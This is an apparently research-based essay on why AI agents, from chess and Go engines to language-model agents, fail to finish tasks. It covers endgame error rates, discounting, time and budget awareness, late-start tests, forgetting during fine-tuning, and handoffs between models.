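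The study is more useful for showing how much an engine's accuracy can vary between endgames. Lc0's error rate in won positions ranged from 0.1% with king and rook against king to 3.4% with king, bishop and knight against king and pawn.

Stockfish had an even narrower weakness. With king, queen and rook against king and pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the won positions that Stockfish misplayed, but in only 57.5% of those it played correctly. Its error rate was thus about 0.4% when the pawn was under attack and 0.08% when it was not. Lc0 showed no such increase. A single error rate for the endgame would hide this weakness, and a specialist trained on endings in general might not fix it.

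### Solving Go endgames in parts

Go has no tablebases. Captures in chess leave fewer pieces and a smaller problem, whereas a Go board usually fills up as the game goes on. Late in a game of Go, however, settled stones and territory can divide the rest of the board into small regions that don't affect one another. A method called decomposition search can then find perfect play, as Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, describe:

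1. Find the stones and territory that are already safe.
2. Split the remaining points into independent regions.
3. Search each region separately, and work out how much each possible move there would improve the player's position. This improvement is the move's *incentive*.
4. If one incentive is at least as good as all the others, play that move. Some incentives can't be ranked against each other, and in that case search ahead among the best candidates only.

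The solver can handle endgames more than 60 moves long, because it never searches all the combinations of moves across the whole board.

Husna and Müller used it to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which follows AlphaZero's design. They began with 22 problems that Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe published in 1994. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. Husna (2024) recounts in *Analyzing KataGo* that Berlekamp once beat a Japanese champion from such a position, then swapped sides and won again.

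KataGo's strong network found a correct move in 58% of the original problems without search and in 74% with 100 search steps. On 126 easier positions, taken from games that the solver played perfectly against itself, it scored 94% without search and 98% with 100 steps. When Husna and Müller repeatedly doubled the number of search steps, up to 102,400, the strong network's success rate first rose and then began to fall.

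They also had KataGo play endings against the solver. KataGo took White, which wins with perfect play, in 120 positions from the perfect games, and won 109 and lost 11. The solver won all 120 as White. Husna's thesis reports that KataGo searched 100 steps per move, while the later paper reports 500.

KataGo can be 98% accurate on single moves and still lose 9% of games, because each game requires several accurate moves. A program that errs on 1.7% of its moves would lose about 10% of games that each require six accurate moves. The losses therefore don't show that KataGo gets worse as the end approaches.

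One of the original problems, in which the only winning move is K1, is a clearer case of missing skill. KataGo's network gave K1 a probability of 10% and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. Even with 200,000 steps, the search never chose K1. It switched among the three losing moves and estimated White's chance of winning at 30–34%, although White wins with perfect play.

In the Lc0 examples, a longer search eventually reached positions that the network evaluated correctly. KataGo's search found no such positions here, so extra steps only averaged more wrong estimates. Husna and Müller noticed that KataGo often mishandles long corridors where several moves have similar values, and tends to choose a simple capture worth slightly less. They didn't run enough experiments to explain why. Their problems are composed puzzles with a half-point margin, and the results don't show how often KataGo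 would face such choices in ordinary games.

In their talk, Haque, Husna and colleagues mention a simpler endgame failure in KataGo. It sometimes passed when far ahead, although passing lost the game immediately. They attribute this to a programmer's oversight that was easy to fix, so retraining the network would have been the wrong remedy.

### Parity and waiting moves

Some endings depend on exact counting. In *zugzwang*, a player would be safe if they could pass, but they have to move, and every move makes their position worse. A *waiting move* passes the turn to the opponent without changing anything important. If both players have waiting moves, the result can depend on whether the total number of these moves is odd or even.

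Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, argue that neural networks have particular trouble with this kind of problem. The *parity* of a string of zeros and ones is

$$\text{parity}(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = (x_1+x_2+\cdots+x_n) \bmod 2.$$

In a parity problem, changing any one digit reverses the answer. If one digit is hidden and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the others give no information about the answer. In chess, by contrast, a player who sees most of the board can usually make a fair guess about who is winning, and networks learn well from such partial clues.

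Zhou and Riis used Nim, a game in which players take turns removing counters from one heap at a time and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the winner by writing the heap sizes in binary and checking whether each column contains an even number of ones. If all columns do, the player to move loses. Heaps of 3 and 2 are 11 and 10 in binary. The right-hand column has a single one, so the player to move can win by taking one counter from the larger heap, leaving 2 and 2. Zhou and Riis's AlphaZero-style program became proficient only with fewer than ten heaps, although they had expected such a program to handle 50 or more.

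The next test used a chess position in which pawn moves imitate heaps of 3 and 2. Lc0's network gave the winning pawn move a probability of 20.7% and a losing one 50.4%. Its value estimates were much better, with a 90% chance of winning after the correct move and 18% after the wrong one, so the search corrected the choice within a few steps. The example shows poor move probabilities, but it doesn't show that the value estimate failed at parity.

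The tablebase results suggest that the difficulty has limits. King and pawn against king depends heavily on zugzwang, because the kings often stand face to face and whoever must move has to give way. Lc0's strong network made only five mistakes in 8,596 such positions, and none when it used search. Zhou and Riis likewise found that their program could master very small Nim boards.

Endings with a pawn on each side accounted for 423 of the 714 four-piece mistakes that remained after 400 search steps. The cause might be parity or long promotion races like the one described earlier. To help separate the two, an evaluator could use a tablebase to list the zugzwang positions, in which the player to move would do better if it were the opponent's turn, and compare the error rate there with the rate in other pawn endings of similar decision depth and $b/n$. A higher rate in the zugzwang positions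 would point to parity.

Zhou and Riis also distinguish two kinds of mastery. A *champion* gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, perhaps by steering towards familiar situations. An *expert* finds a correct move in any position that legal play can reach. In Nim with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, a program can become a champion by memorising the first move, taking both counters from the larger heap, because all later moves are equivalent. To be an expert, it must tell whether any number of single counters is odd or even.

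The Alberta chess studies count every position equally, so they measure expertise. A network can do badly at rare decision depths and still win nearly all its games. A test of whether an engine finishes its own games should therefore use positions from those games.

### What newer engines change

Lc0 has since moved to a transformer, the type of network used in language models. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined one called BT4, which plays at grandmaster level without search. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately with the queen, but BT4 gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the mate's lower probability to internal signals that gave too much weight to defence. This single position was chosen for study, so it gives no error rate, but it shows that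 a much stronger network can still rank another move above a mate in one.

Search remains a powerful way to correct a network's mistakes, but its design matters. Zhou and Riis describe a game in which an earlier Lc0 network missed a forced mate in five, and its search hadn't found the mate after more than a million positions. They note that Stockfish's kind of search would normally find the mate almost at once because it checks forcing lines much more systematically.

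Endgame tablebases, which give perfect play, now add little to Stockfish's match results. In a 2026 forum thread, *Tablebase suggestion*, the user Jouni reported 50,000 fast games between Stockfish with six-piece tablebases and Stockfish without them. The version without tablebases scored 1.26 Elo lower, with a margin of error of 1.46. Either Stockfish already plays these endings almost perfectly, or few of the games depended on them. Checking the positions reached in those games against a tablebase could show which explanation is right.

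The Alberta error counts for chess only cover versions up to Lc0 0.29, so they record the mistakes of older networks. Assessing a current engine would require repeating the test. The new test could cover positions with up to seven pieces, rather than stopping at four or five, because the seven-piece tables are now complete.

### Phases without a perfect answer

A tablebase can show that an engine plays rook endings badly, but not that it plays them worse than middlegames, because there is no table of perfect middlegame moves that would let both error rates be measured by the same standard.

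An evaluator can make part of the comparison within the solved endings by taking positions with four to seven pieces from an engine's games, matching them on $b/n$, and checking whether mistakes become more common as pieces disappear. Haque's results suggest that they become less common for Lc0. Without search, its average error rate fell from 1.86% with five pieces to 0.23% with four and 0.009% with three. The five-piece figure comes from a single difficult ending, and the positions aren't matched, so the trend is only suggestive.

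For earlier phases, the evaluator has to use a stronger engine to judge moves. A tablebase can show how often that engine is wrong. The evaluator runs the engine on moves in solved endings, compares its scores with the true results, and treats the rate of disagreement as a rough minimum for its error rate elsewhere. If the engine misses one mistake in 20 in simple endings, a small difference between an agent's middlegame and endgame scores means little. Most tasks outside games have no solved part on which to check a judge this way.

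The Alberta counts don't show whether an engine makes progress, because Haque and colleagues accepted any move that kept the win. They didn't measure how often Lc0 would run into the fifty-move rule, but left that for later work. An evaluator can test for progress by letting the engine play on from a won position and recording the distance to mate after each of its moves. If the distance doesn't fall over many moves while the position remains won, the engine can hold its advantage but isn't using it to finish the game.

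## Checking whether the agent has any reason to finish

An engine that holds a won position for a hundred moves without getting closer to mate may be doing what its training rewarded. If a win counts as 1 no matter when it comes, an agent that maximises its chance of winning rates a certain win in 10 moves the same as a certain win in 50.

A *discount* gives the agent a reason to finish. It is a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 that multiplies the reward once for every move the agent takes, so a win after $n$ moves is worth $\gamma^n$. With a discount of 0.99, a win in 10 moves is worth 0.90 and a win in 50 moves is worth 0.61.

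Delay is risky even without a discount, because agents make mistakes. If an agent has a 0.2% chance of making a mistake on each move, its chance of making at least one is $1-0.998^{30} \approx 6\%$ in 30 moves and 33% in 200. Not every mistake loses the win, but the opponent has more of them to exploit in a longer game.

An agent that accounted for its own mistakes when estimating its chance of winning would prefer a shorter win even without a discount on later rewards, because a longer win leaves more chances to make a mistake. It becomes indifferent between the two when it treats every won position as a certain win, which would be true only if it played perfectly.

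### How strong the discount should be

Discounting future rewards too strongly makes an agent gamble. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, it would give up a certain win in 50 moves for an attempt to win in 10 that succeeds only 67% of the time. If the quick attempt succeeds 90% of the time, the discount factor has to be above about 0.9974 before the agent prefers the certain win.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a discount is safe. Let $p$ be a policy's chance of success, $L$ the average number of steps in its successful runs, and $\varepsilon = 1-\gamma$. For small $\varepsilon$, the discounted value of the policy is approximately

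$$p\,\bigl(1-\varepsilon(L-1)\bigr).$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, any difference in $p$ outweighs any difference in $L$, so length only decides between policies that succeed equally often. Ayoub and colleagues proved that such a discount exists whenever the agent chooses from a finite set of policies and each run has a maximum length. How close to 1 it must be depends on the task. They advise moving the discount away from 1 until training accuracy starts to fall.

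Researchers applied a discount to language models that solve mathematics problems, shrinking the reward for a correct answer with every token of reasoning. On a set of grade-school problems, one model's answers became 22% shorter while its accuracy stayed at 91%. Another model's answers became 13% shorter while its accuracy stayed at 81%. In a separate experiment, strengthening the discount kept shortening answers but could also reduce accuracy.

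The discount also damaged the end of some answers. When it applied to the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on the grade-school problems dropped by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting that the automatic checker needed, or cut zeros off long numbers. Ayoub and colleagues therefore stopped discounting the final answer. A designer who wants a coding agent to work faster could likewise exempt the final tests and the delivery from the discount.

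### Leela's won positions

In August 2018, Leela Chess Zero gained access to endgame tablebases and began to play some endings worse. *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (crem, 2018), a post on the project's blog, explains why. The new version could look up whether a position was won, drawn or lost, but not how far away the next capture or pawn move was. It could use the tables only for positions directly after a capture or pawn move, so it had to choose the moves in between without them.

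In crem's example, Leela has a 99% chance of winning with seven pieces on the board. It gives away material to reach a six-piece position that the tables list as won, because that counts as 100%. It has to play on from there by itself, and the new position may be very hard to win. Leela fairly often drew or lost such games when it would have won or drawn them without the tables. On average, the tables still made it stronger.

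The 99% was an estimate of Leela's own results, while the 100% assumed perfect play by both sides. If Leela could win the six-piece position only 80% of the time, the exchange lowered its chances by 19 percentage points while appearing to raise them by one.

Tables with distances would have identified which winning moves made progress. The developers had written the code for these tables but hadn't tested it in time for the release. Leela now has an optional setting that limits the network to winning moves with the shortest distance to a capture or pawn move. This speeds up the win, though it doesn't always find the quickest mate.

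### The moves-left output

Tables help only when few pieces remain. For longer games, Lc0's developers added the output that predicts how many moves are left. They used it in search to shorten wins, and they also hoped to use it in self-play so that the network would learn to avoid aimless moves even when the search ignored the prediction.

The prediction enters the choice of move as a small bonus. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* gives the settings. The bonus applies only when the value estimate $Q$, which runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, is above 0.80 or below −0.80. The engine multiplies the number of moves saved by a constant and caps the result at 0.03. Calling this capped number $m$, the bonus is

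$$m\,\bigl(1.65\,|Q| - 0.65\,Q^2\bigr).$$

The term in brackets rises from 0.90 at $|Q| = 0.80$ to 1 when the result is certain, so the engine applies nearly the whole bonus as soon as $|Q|$ crosses the threshold. The bonus favours shorter games when the engine is winning and longer games when it is losing.

A bonus of 0.03 is worth at most 1.5 percentage points of winning chances in a game without draws, while a discount of 0.99 makes a win in 10 moves worth 30 points more than a win in 50. The moves-left output is therefore much closer to a tie-breaker, and the threshold stops it from applying in positions where the result is still in doubt.

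There is little evidence that it works. In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length*, the user brianr reports that the output doesn't seem to make Lc0 stronger but does reduce its "trolling", the players' name for long, pointless manoeuvres in won games. This is plausible because, at the error rate that Haque and colleagues measured for Lc0 with search in four-piece endings, even 200 extra moves would spoil fewer than 1% of wins.

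Another user in the thread, yurikvelo, points out that the length of a game can mean the distance to mate or the distance to the point where an adjudicator stops the game, for example at a lead of five pawns. If training games stop early, an output trained on them predicts when the game will stop, which may be long before mate.

### Indecision in DeepMind's chess network

The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained at Google DeepMind had no such tie-breaker, so it switched between winning plans. Stockfish outputs the number of moves to mate for every forced mate it finds, but the researchers discarded that number when they labelled all mates 100% in the training data.

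The network's top bin also grouped very large advantages together, because it included every lead of about 13 pawns or more. More bins would not have separated a mate in three from a mate in five, because both had the same label. Labels that fell slightly with each extra move to mate would have separated the two, but the researchers didn't test this.

The workaround uses Stockfish to finish the game. If the network gives each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, and Stockfish confirms this, the agent plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. The agent's results against people and other programs therefore don't show how well the network finishes games on its own.

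The network also had no access to the game's history, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The researchers checked for this separately and set the win percentage of any such move to 50%. That prevents an immediate repetition, but the network still can't avoid positions where the opponent can force one.

Language models can have the same difficulty. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had them play chess against each other in *ChessArena*. When the models saw only the current board, games often ended in a draw by fivefold repetition, so the researchers added the last ten moves to the input. An agent that keeps repeating positions may lack a record of where it has been, and a reward for speed wouldn't provide one.

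### Mating with and without a measure of distance

Access to the distance to mate can turn a player that rarely finishes into one that always does. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) asked language models to write every weight of small game-playing networks directly from the rules, without training the networks on any games. Claude Opus 5 built two networks for king and rook against king. The first used general heuristics and could force mate against every defence from 8.66% of the 175,168 positions. The second looked up the distance to mate and could force mate from all of them, in at most 16 moves. With a queen in place of the rook, the figures were 29.16% and 100%.

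The distance table contains the full solution, since a player who always takes the shortest route to mate plays perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of network can carry out a long plan if it has a correct measure of progress, but not that a reward for speed would have been enough for the first network to find the plan.

Claude Sonnet 5 built another pair of networks, and Garrido Merchán measured separately whether they kept the win and whether they made progress. Each network played 3,000 games against an opponent that always chose the worst reply for the network.

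| | King and rook v king | King and queen v king |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with a mate in one where the network plays it | 84.9% | 100% |
| Positions where its move reduces the distance to mate | 7.0% | 39.1% |
| Games that end in mate | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| Games in which it loses the piece or gives stalemate | 58.6% | 0% |
| Games that reach the move limit | 40.9% | 90.9% |

The queen network never lost its queen or allowed an avoidable stalemate, in these games or in any of the 144,508 legal positions. A check for mistakes that change the outcome would reveal no problem, yet the network failed to finish nine games out of ten. The rook network had both faults. Rewarding it for speed could have made matters worse, because it already lost its rook in most games.

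### The hidden clock

In a task with a fixed length, the best action can depend on how much time is left. An agent that can't observe the time left may therefore choose badly near the end, even if it has learned everything its input allows.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. An agent starts in state A. On each step it can stay there for no reward, or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every later step. If the task lasts two steps, we can solve it by working backwards from the last step.

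| Steps left | Total if the agent stays | Total if it jumps | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Jump |
| 2 | 0 now, then 1 for jumping | 1 now, then −1 in the trap | Stay |

The best plan is to stay and then jump, for a total of 1. An agent that sees only "A" has to follow the same rule on both steps. If it jumps with probability $q$ each time, its average total is $q(1-q)$, which is at most 0.25. With three or more steps, its best option is never to jump. A tester who looked only at the last step would conclude that the agent didn't know how to finish.

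Hiding the remaining time from an agent also interferes with its learning. The same situation is sometimes followed by more rewards and sometimes by the end of the run, so the agent learns an average that is wrong in both cases. In a small grid world with three steps per run, an agent that couldn't observe the time kept walking towards goals it had no time to reach, even though each step carried a penalty. It learned to stay put when the goal was too far away once it had a separate set of values for each time step.

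Pardo and colleagues also added the remaining time, as a single number, to the agent's input in 19 simulated control tasks, most of them with robots that walk or hop. This significantly improved performance and made training more stable. Agents without this input often did as well at first but then stopped improving. As they got better, they fell over less and reached the time limit more often, so the inconsistent endings became more common in their training.

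Some of the agents that were given the remaining time learned new ways to finish. A hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance but would have led to a fall if the episode had continued. In another task, an agent driving a car stuck in a queue could wait or try to overtake, and each attempt carried a 10% risk of a crash. The agent learned to weigh that risk against its distance from the exit and the time it had left.

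The robot's dive is a good ending only if the task really ends at the deadline. Many tasks have a time limit only in training, where designers use it to restart the agent in varied situations. For these tasks, Pardo and colleagues recommend leaving the remaining time out of the agent's input. When time runs out, training should add the estimated value of the last state, as if the run had continued. A hopping agent trained this way on 200-step runs learned to keep going for at least a million steps.

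### Telling language model agents what they have left

Language model agents often work under limits on time, tokens or tool calls, and they may not see how much remains. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of models negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. Each message used as much time as it would take to say aloud. Some pairs learned the time limit only at the start, while others also saw the remaining seconds on every turn.

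With GPT-5.1 (2025), the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but the odds of a given offer being accepted were more than six times as high with the countdown. Without it, the models kept bargaining even though workable deals were available.

The same model closed 98–100% of deals when the limit was five to nine turns instead of a number of seconds, so it could evidently negotiate and finish. But a turn limit is easier to follow, because the model doesn't have to work out how much time each message takes.

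A missing clock was only part of the problem. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a message to act urgently because the deadline was approaching, GPT-5.1 closed even more deals, although the message contained no information about the time left. Follow-up experiments compared the countdown with an instruction to estimate the remaining time before each action:

| Share of negotiations ending in a deal | Limit stated once | Instruction to track time | Countdown every turn |
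|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

The best remedy differed between models, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a countdown will work for a newer agent. Only five of the original ten model configurations showed a statistically significant gain from the countdown. Some of the others made almost no deals with or without it, which suggests that they couldn't negotiate well enough for it to help.

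*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) proposes a *budget tracker* for agents that search or use other tools. The tracker begins with brief advice on how to use tools at different budget levels. On every later step, it adds each tool's used and remaining budget to the agent's input. This requires no further training, so an evaluator can easily compare runs with and without it.

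Knowing the remaining budget is most useful to an agent that can judge how much it still needs. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents at each step to give a lower and an upper limit on the budget they would need to finish, and to warn if they were unlikely to finish. Across five leading agents and four environments, ability at the task correlated only weakly with skill at this estimate (about 0.35). Using these signals to stop early saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, but an agent that stops too early can also abandon work it could have completed.

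### Recording results and progress separately

To test whether an agent has any reason to finish, a tester can start it in states from which it can still succeed and record, after each action, whether success is still possible and whether the agent has moved closer to it. The tester should report the two rates separately, because an average would hide the failure of an agent like the queen network, which always kept the win but seldom moved closer to mate.

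In chess endings, a tablebase gives both answers. Let $d$ be the number of moves the winning side needs to force mate against the best defence. A move makes progress if $d$ is lower on that side's next turn, assuming the opponent replies with the best defence. This definition excludes progress caused by the opponent's mistakes, which would otherwise make an aimless agent look purposeful.

This standard is demanding because only a move on a shortest route to mate lowers $d$, and every other winning move leaves it the same or raises it. When the DeepMind network chose a mate in five over a mate in three, $d$ rose from 3 to 4, since one of the five moves had then been played. A single increase like that is harmless, so the evaluator should also record the average change in $d$ over a longer stretch.

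Suppose an agent needs 16 moves to win a rook ending. If 70% of its moves lower $d$ by one and the rest raise it by one, it lowers $d$ by an average of 0.4 per move and needs about 40 moves. At 60%, the average is 0.2 and it needs about 80 moves, so the opponent can claim a draw under the fifty-move rule before the agent wins.

The average change is also more informative for the queen network. If the 61% of moves that made no progress had left $d$ unchanged, a ten-move win would have taken about 26 moves, within the limit of 30. But most games ran out of moves, so either many moves increased $d$, or the network did worse in the positions that arose in its games than in the average legal position.

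Two details of chess need separate treatment:

- Tablebases take no account of earlier positions, so a move can keep the win in the table and still allow a draw by repetition. Check the game record for repetitions, and report those draws apart from outcome-changing mistakes.
- When pawns are on the board, use depth to zeroing instead of depth to mate. Count any capture or pawn move that keeps the win as progress, because the distance starts afresh after it.

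Other tasks need a substitute for $d$ that someone other than the agent can measure, such as the number of required features that still fail their tests. A stronger agent or a person can check whether success is still possible by trying to finish from the saved state. Neither method is as reliable as a tablebase. A useful step such as reorganising code may temporarily make more tests fail, which is another reason to look at longer stretches.

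If the agent keeps the result but makes little progress, the next step is to change only its reason to finish. With Lc0, this needs no training. The evaluator plays the same won positions twice with the same network, defender and number of search steps, once with the maximum moves-left bonus at 0 and once at its normal setting. If the bonus shortens the wins without spoiling more of them, indifference was causing at least part of the delay. For other agents, the equivalent change may be a mild discount on later rewards during training or a clock the agent can see.

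If the change makes no difference, the agent may not have learned which actions bring it closer to the end. A stronger reward for speed would then mostly encourage it to take risks.

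## Starting an agent from a late state

An agent with good reason to finish may still fail because it never learned how or because it reaches the last phase in a bad position. A late-start test helps separate these causes by placing the agent in a late state that it didn't have to reach itself.

### Running the test

1. Save late states from successful runs by the agent, by stronger agents or by people. The success shows that the task was still solvable from there. Set some of the states aside for step 5.

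2. Check that the states restore correctly. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, restored each of 200 trial states five times. A fixed script then played on from the five copies and from the live original, and all six had to end identically. All 200 states passed. Repeating an agent's saved actions is less dependable. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) describes computer-use agents whose replays sometimes drifted away from the saved run because of screen timing, so the experimenters retried up to three times.

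3. Let the agent make complete runs. Among those that reach the last phase, record the share that finish.

4. Place the same agent in the saved states, without further training, and record the share it finishes.

5. Train a fresh copy of the agent from the saved states only, then test it on the states set aside.

| Agent that got there itself | Same agent placed there | Fresh copy trained there | Likely explanation |
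|---|---|---|---|
| Often fails | Finishes | Finishes | Errors inherited from earlier steps, or a misleading history |
| Often fails | Often fails | Finishes | Too little training on late states, or interference |
| Often fails | Often fails | Often fails | An objective that doesn't reward finishing, missing information, or a phase too hard for this kind of agent |
| Finishes | Often fails | Finishes | The agent relies on a record or memory of its own run |

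If only the fresh copy finishes, training the original network further on a mix of early and late starts can help show whether it failed from lack of practice or from interference. Interference is more likely if the network gets better at each phase only by getting worse at the other.

A chess network whose only input is the board responds to a position in the same way whether it reached that position in play or was started there. If such a network finishes more often from saved positions than in its own games, the saved positions must differ from the ones it reaches itself. An agent with a memory or a written record can also respond differently to the same state, depending on how it got there.

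### Learning late states at the expense of early ones

In 2020, Fedus and colleagues took agents that learned Atari games from the screen and trained fresh copies of them from late states. For Montezuma's Revenge they used Rainbow, which learns to predict the future score after each possible action, and added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent quickly reached 6,600 points and stayed there through 200 million frames of training.

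The researchers then created an identical agent and started each of its games in the position where the first agent had got stuck. The new agent reliably made progress from there, and its highest score over repeated attempts was 14,500. It got past that position whether it began with the first agent's weights or random ones.

Fedus and colleagues concluded that interference was the cause. As the first agent learned about the later rooms, it became worse at reaching them.

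There were three other possible explanations for why the agent got stuck. It might never have discovered what lay beyond the sticking point, but its stored experience already included situations from there. It might have needed more training or a larger network, but neither longer training nor a network with the capacity of two agents took it past 6,600 points.

A second experiment measured the interference more directly. The researchers divided each game into stretches with the same score, trained the network on examples from one stretch, and checked how its prediction errors changed in the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five stretches made the predictions for the other four worse. In Pong, training on one stretch generally improved the predictions for all of them. Starting a fresh agent from a late state in Pong also brought no significant gain. In Breakout,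 training on late stretches harmed the predictions for early ones more than the reverse.

The order of the training data probably adds to the problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent first trained almost entirely on the opening stretch, then on a mixture, and later almost entirely on the last stretch it had reached. After that, its training shifted back and forth between stretches.

Fedus and colleagues repeated the late-start experiment across the full collection of Atari games with a Rainbow agent that had no bonus for unfamiliar situations. They took a run from the agent's stored experience and started the new agent at the point where the score first reached its maximum.

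| Change | Median improvement over the standard agent |
|---|---|
| New agent, started from one late state | 25% |
| New agent, started from several late states | 11.9% |
| Same agent, twice the training | 3.3% |
| Same agent, twice the network capacity | 7.4% in the main text, none in the appendix |

The new agent improved on the old one in 75% of games. With DQN, an older and simpler method, the new agent did better in 74% of games, and the median gain was 17%. Most of the failures came from badly chosen starting points, such as positions with no escape. Starting from several states avoided some of these bad starting points and helped in more games, but the median gain was smaller because the agent had to handle more varied situations.

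The Atari-wide scores are weaker evidence of interference than the prediction errors. The new agent had its own weights, but it also did all its training beyond the old agent's best point. Doubling the old agent's training doesn't control for this, because the old agent still spends much of every game on the early part. The old agent had stored some experience from later in the game, but perhaps not enough to learn from. A single network that started half its games late would have been a useful control, because it would have practiced the late part extensively without a second set of weights.

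### Losing late skills before they are needed

Practising the early phase of a task can also damage skills needed in the late phase. This is a particular risk in *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained network further. A network that starts out good at the last phase may lose that skill while practising the first phase, which it has to get through to reach the last. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a robot task and two games.

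The simulated robot arm had four jobs to do in order: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall, and push an object around a wall. The network could already do the last two, but it forgot them while it practised the first two. On the wall-pushing job, its success rate fell to zero within 100,000 training steps, even though it still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions. When it reached the later jobs in training, it relearned them slowly and did no better overall than a network trained from scratch.

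In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent first learned only the part of the game from Room 7 onward, and then had to play from the beginning. Wołczyk and colleagues regularly placed it in Room 7 to test how well it could still play from there. Its success rate fell considerably, began to recover only after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching the room by itself, and never returned to its original level.

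The third case was NetHack, a dungeon exploration game whose layout changes every time. The network had learned by imitating an expert program over 115 billion steps. It scored more than 5,000 points but rarely left the first level of the dungeon, so fine-tuning gave it little practice on deeper levels. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score, but the best method for preserving its skills raised it to more than 10,000.

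One such method is rehearsal. Before fine-tuning, the researchers save a set $B$ of states from the original training, together with the old network's action probabilities $\pi_*(s)$ in each. During fine-tuning, they add the penalty

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim B}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s)\bigr)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the network in training and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far its probabilities have moved from the old ones. With rehearsal, the robot completed all four jobs in 80% of attempts, and the Montezuma's Revenge agent kept its skill in Room 7.

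*Kickstarting* uses the same penalty, but on the states that the agent currently visits. It failed in the robot task and in Montezuma's Revenge, where it made the agent imitate the old network in early states that the old network had never learned to handle. It also gives no practice in late states until the agent reaches them. In NetHack, where the old network played fairly well from the start of the game, kickstarting gave the highest score. But it struggled to preserve the agent's skill at a puzzle level deeper in the dungeon, while rehearsal on the expert's games preserved it.

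A late-start test at the end of training can't show whether an agent lost a skill or never had it. To find out, testers can save copies of the network during training and start each one from the same late states. A success rate that rises and then falls points to a lost skill, and rehearsal is the natural remedy. Using a larger network is less promising, because Wołczyk and colleagues found forgetting at every size they tried. They also found that agents forgot more when they had more early material to learn. They didn't test networks with more than a billion parameters, so their results don't directly cover large language models.

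### Handing a run to a language model

For a language model agent, a late state includes both its environment, such as files and databases, and the record of the run in its input. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both together. The system reads earlier outputs and tool results from a log because generating them again could change them.

A tester can also restore the world to a late state and vary whether the agent receives the full record of earlier steps, a summary, no record, or a record with planted errors.

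Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested several of these options on 500 real software problems. One model began the work and another took over, always with the edited files in place. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Share of problems solved | Full record | Summary by the first model | No record |
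|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, weaker to stronger | 69.2% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT, weaker to stronger | 67.5% | 68.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude, stronger to weaker | 65.6% | 66.8% | 60.9% |
| GPT, stronger to weaker | 81.0% | 79.8% | 75.4% |

The stronger models did better without the weaker model's record. They did even better when they worked alone from the beginning, solving 79% and 84% of the same problems. The weaker models benefited from a stronger model's record.

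In a late-start test that uses a stronger agent's successful run, a tested agent that sees the full record may finish by following a plan it couldn't have made. Without the record, it has to rediscover what the first agent had learned. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), a Qwen model took over coding tasks from an earlier Qwen run. When the handover came after the first test result, it solved 48% of tasks with the files alone and 56% with the full record. When the handover came after the first edit that followed a failure, the figures were 35% and 48%, though from only 31 runs. A tester should therefore try the same state both with and without the record.

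Giving the agent a summary of the earlier work is a useful middle option. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on 1,039 tasks and found that structured handover notes helped most of the models continue the work.

The score should also cover whether the new agent leaves finished steps alone. *Do Not Restart* (2026) gives the example of an agent that takes over after someone has paid an invoice. The agent still has to send the receipt and confirm delivery, but it must not pay again.

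Few handover experiments make the switch late in a run. Ganz and colleagues made it no later than the median length of the first model's runs, because too few runs lasted longer.

### Errors in the record

To test whether models make more errors after seeing their own earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the previous answers in their running-total task. They set the share of those answers that were wrong and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

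When the history was entirely correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even in the largest models.

Telling the model to check its previous total didn't fully solve the problem. Some models made new mistakes while checking, and the extra text filled their input sooner. Showing only the most recent turns worked much better. This was possible because the model needed only the last total, but most agents also need some older information.

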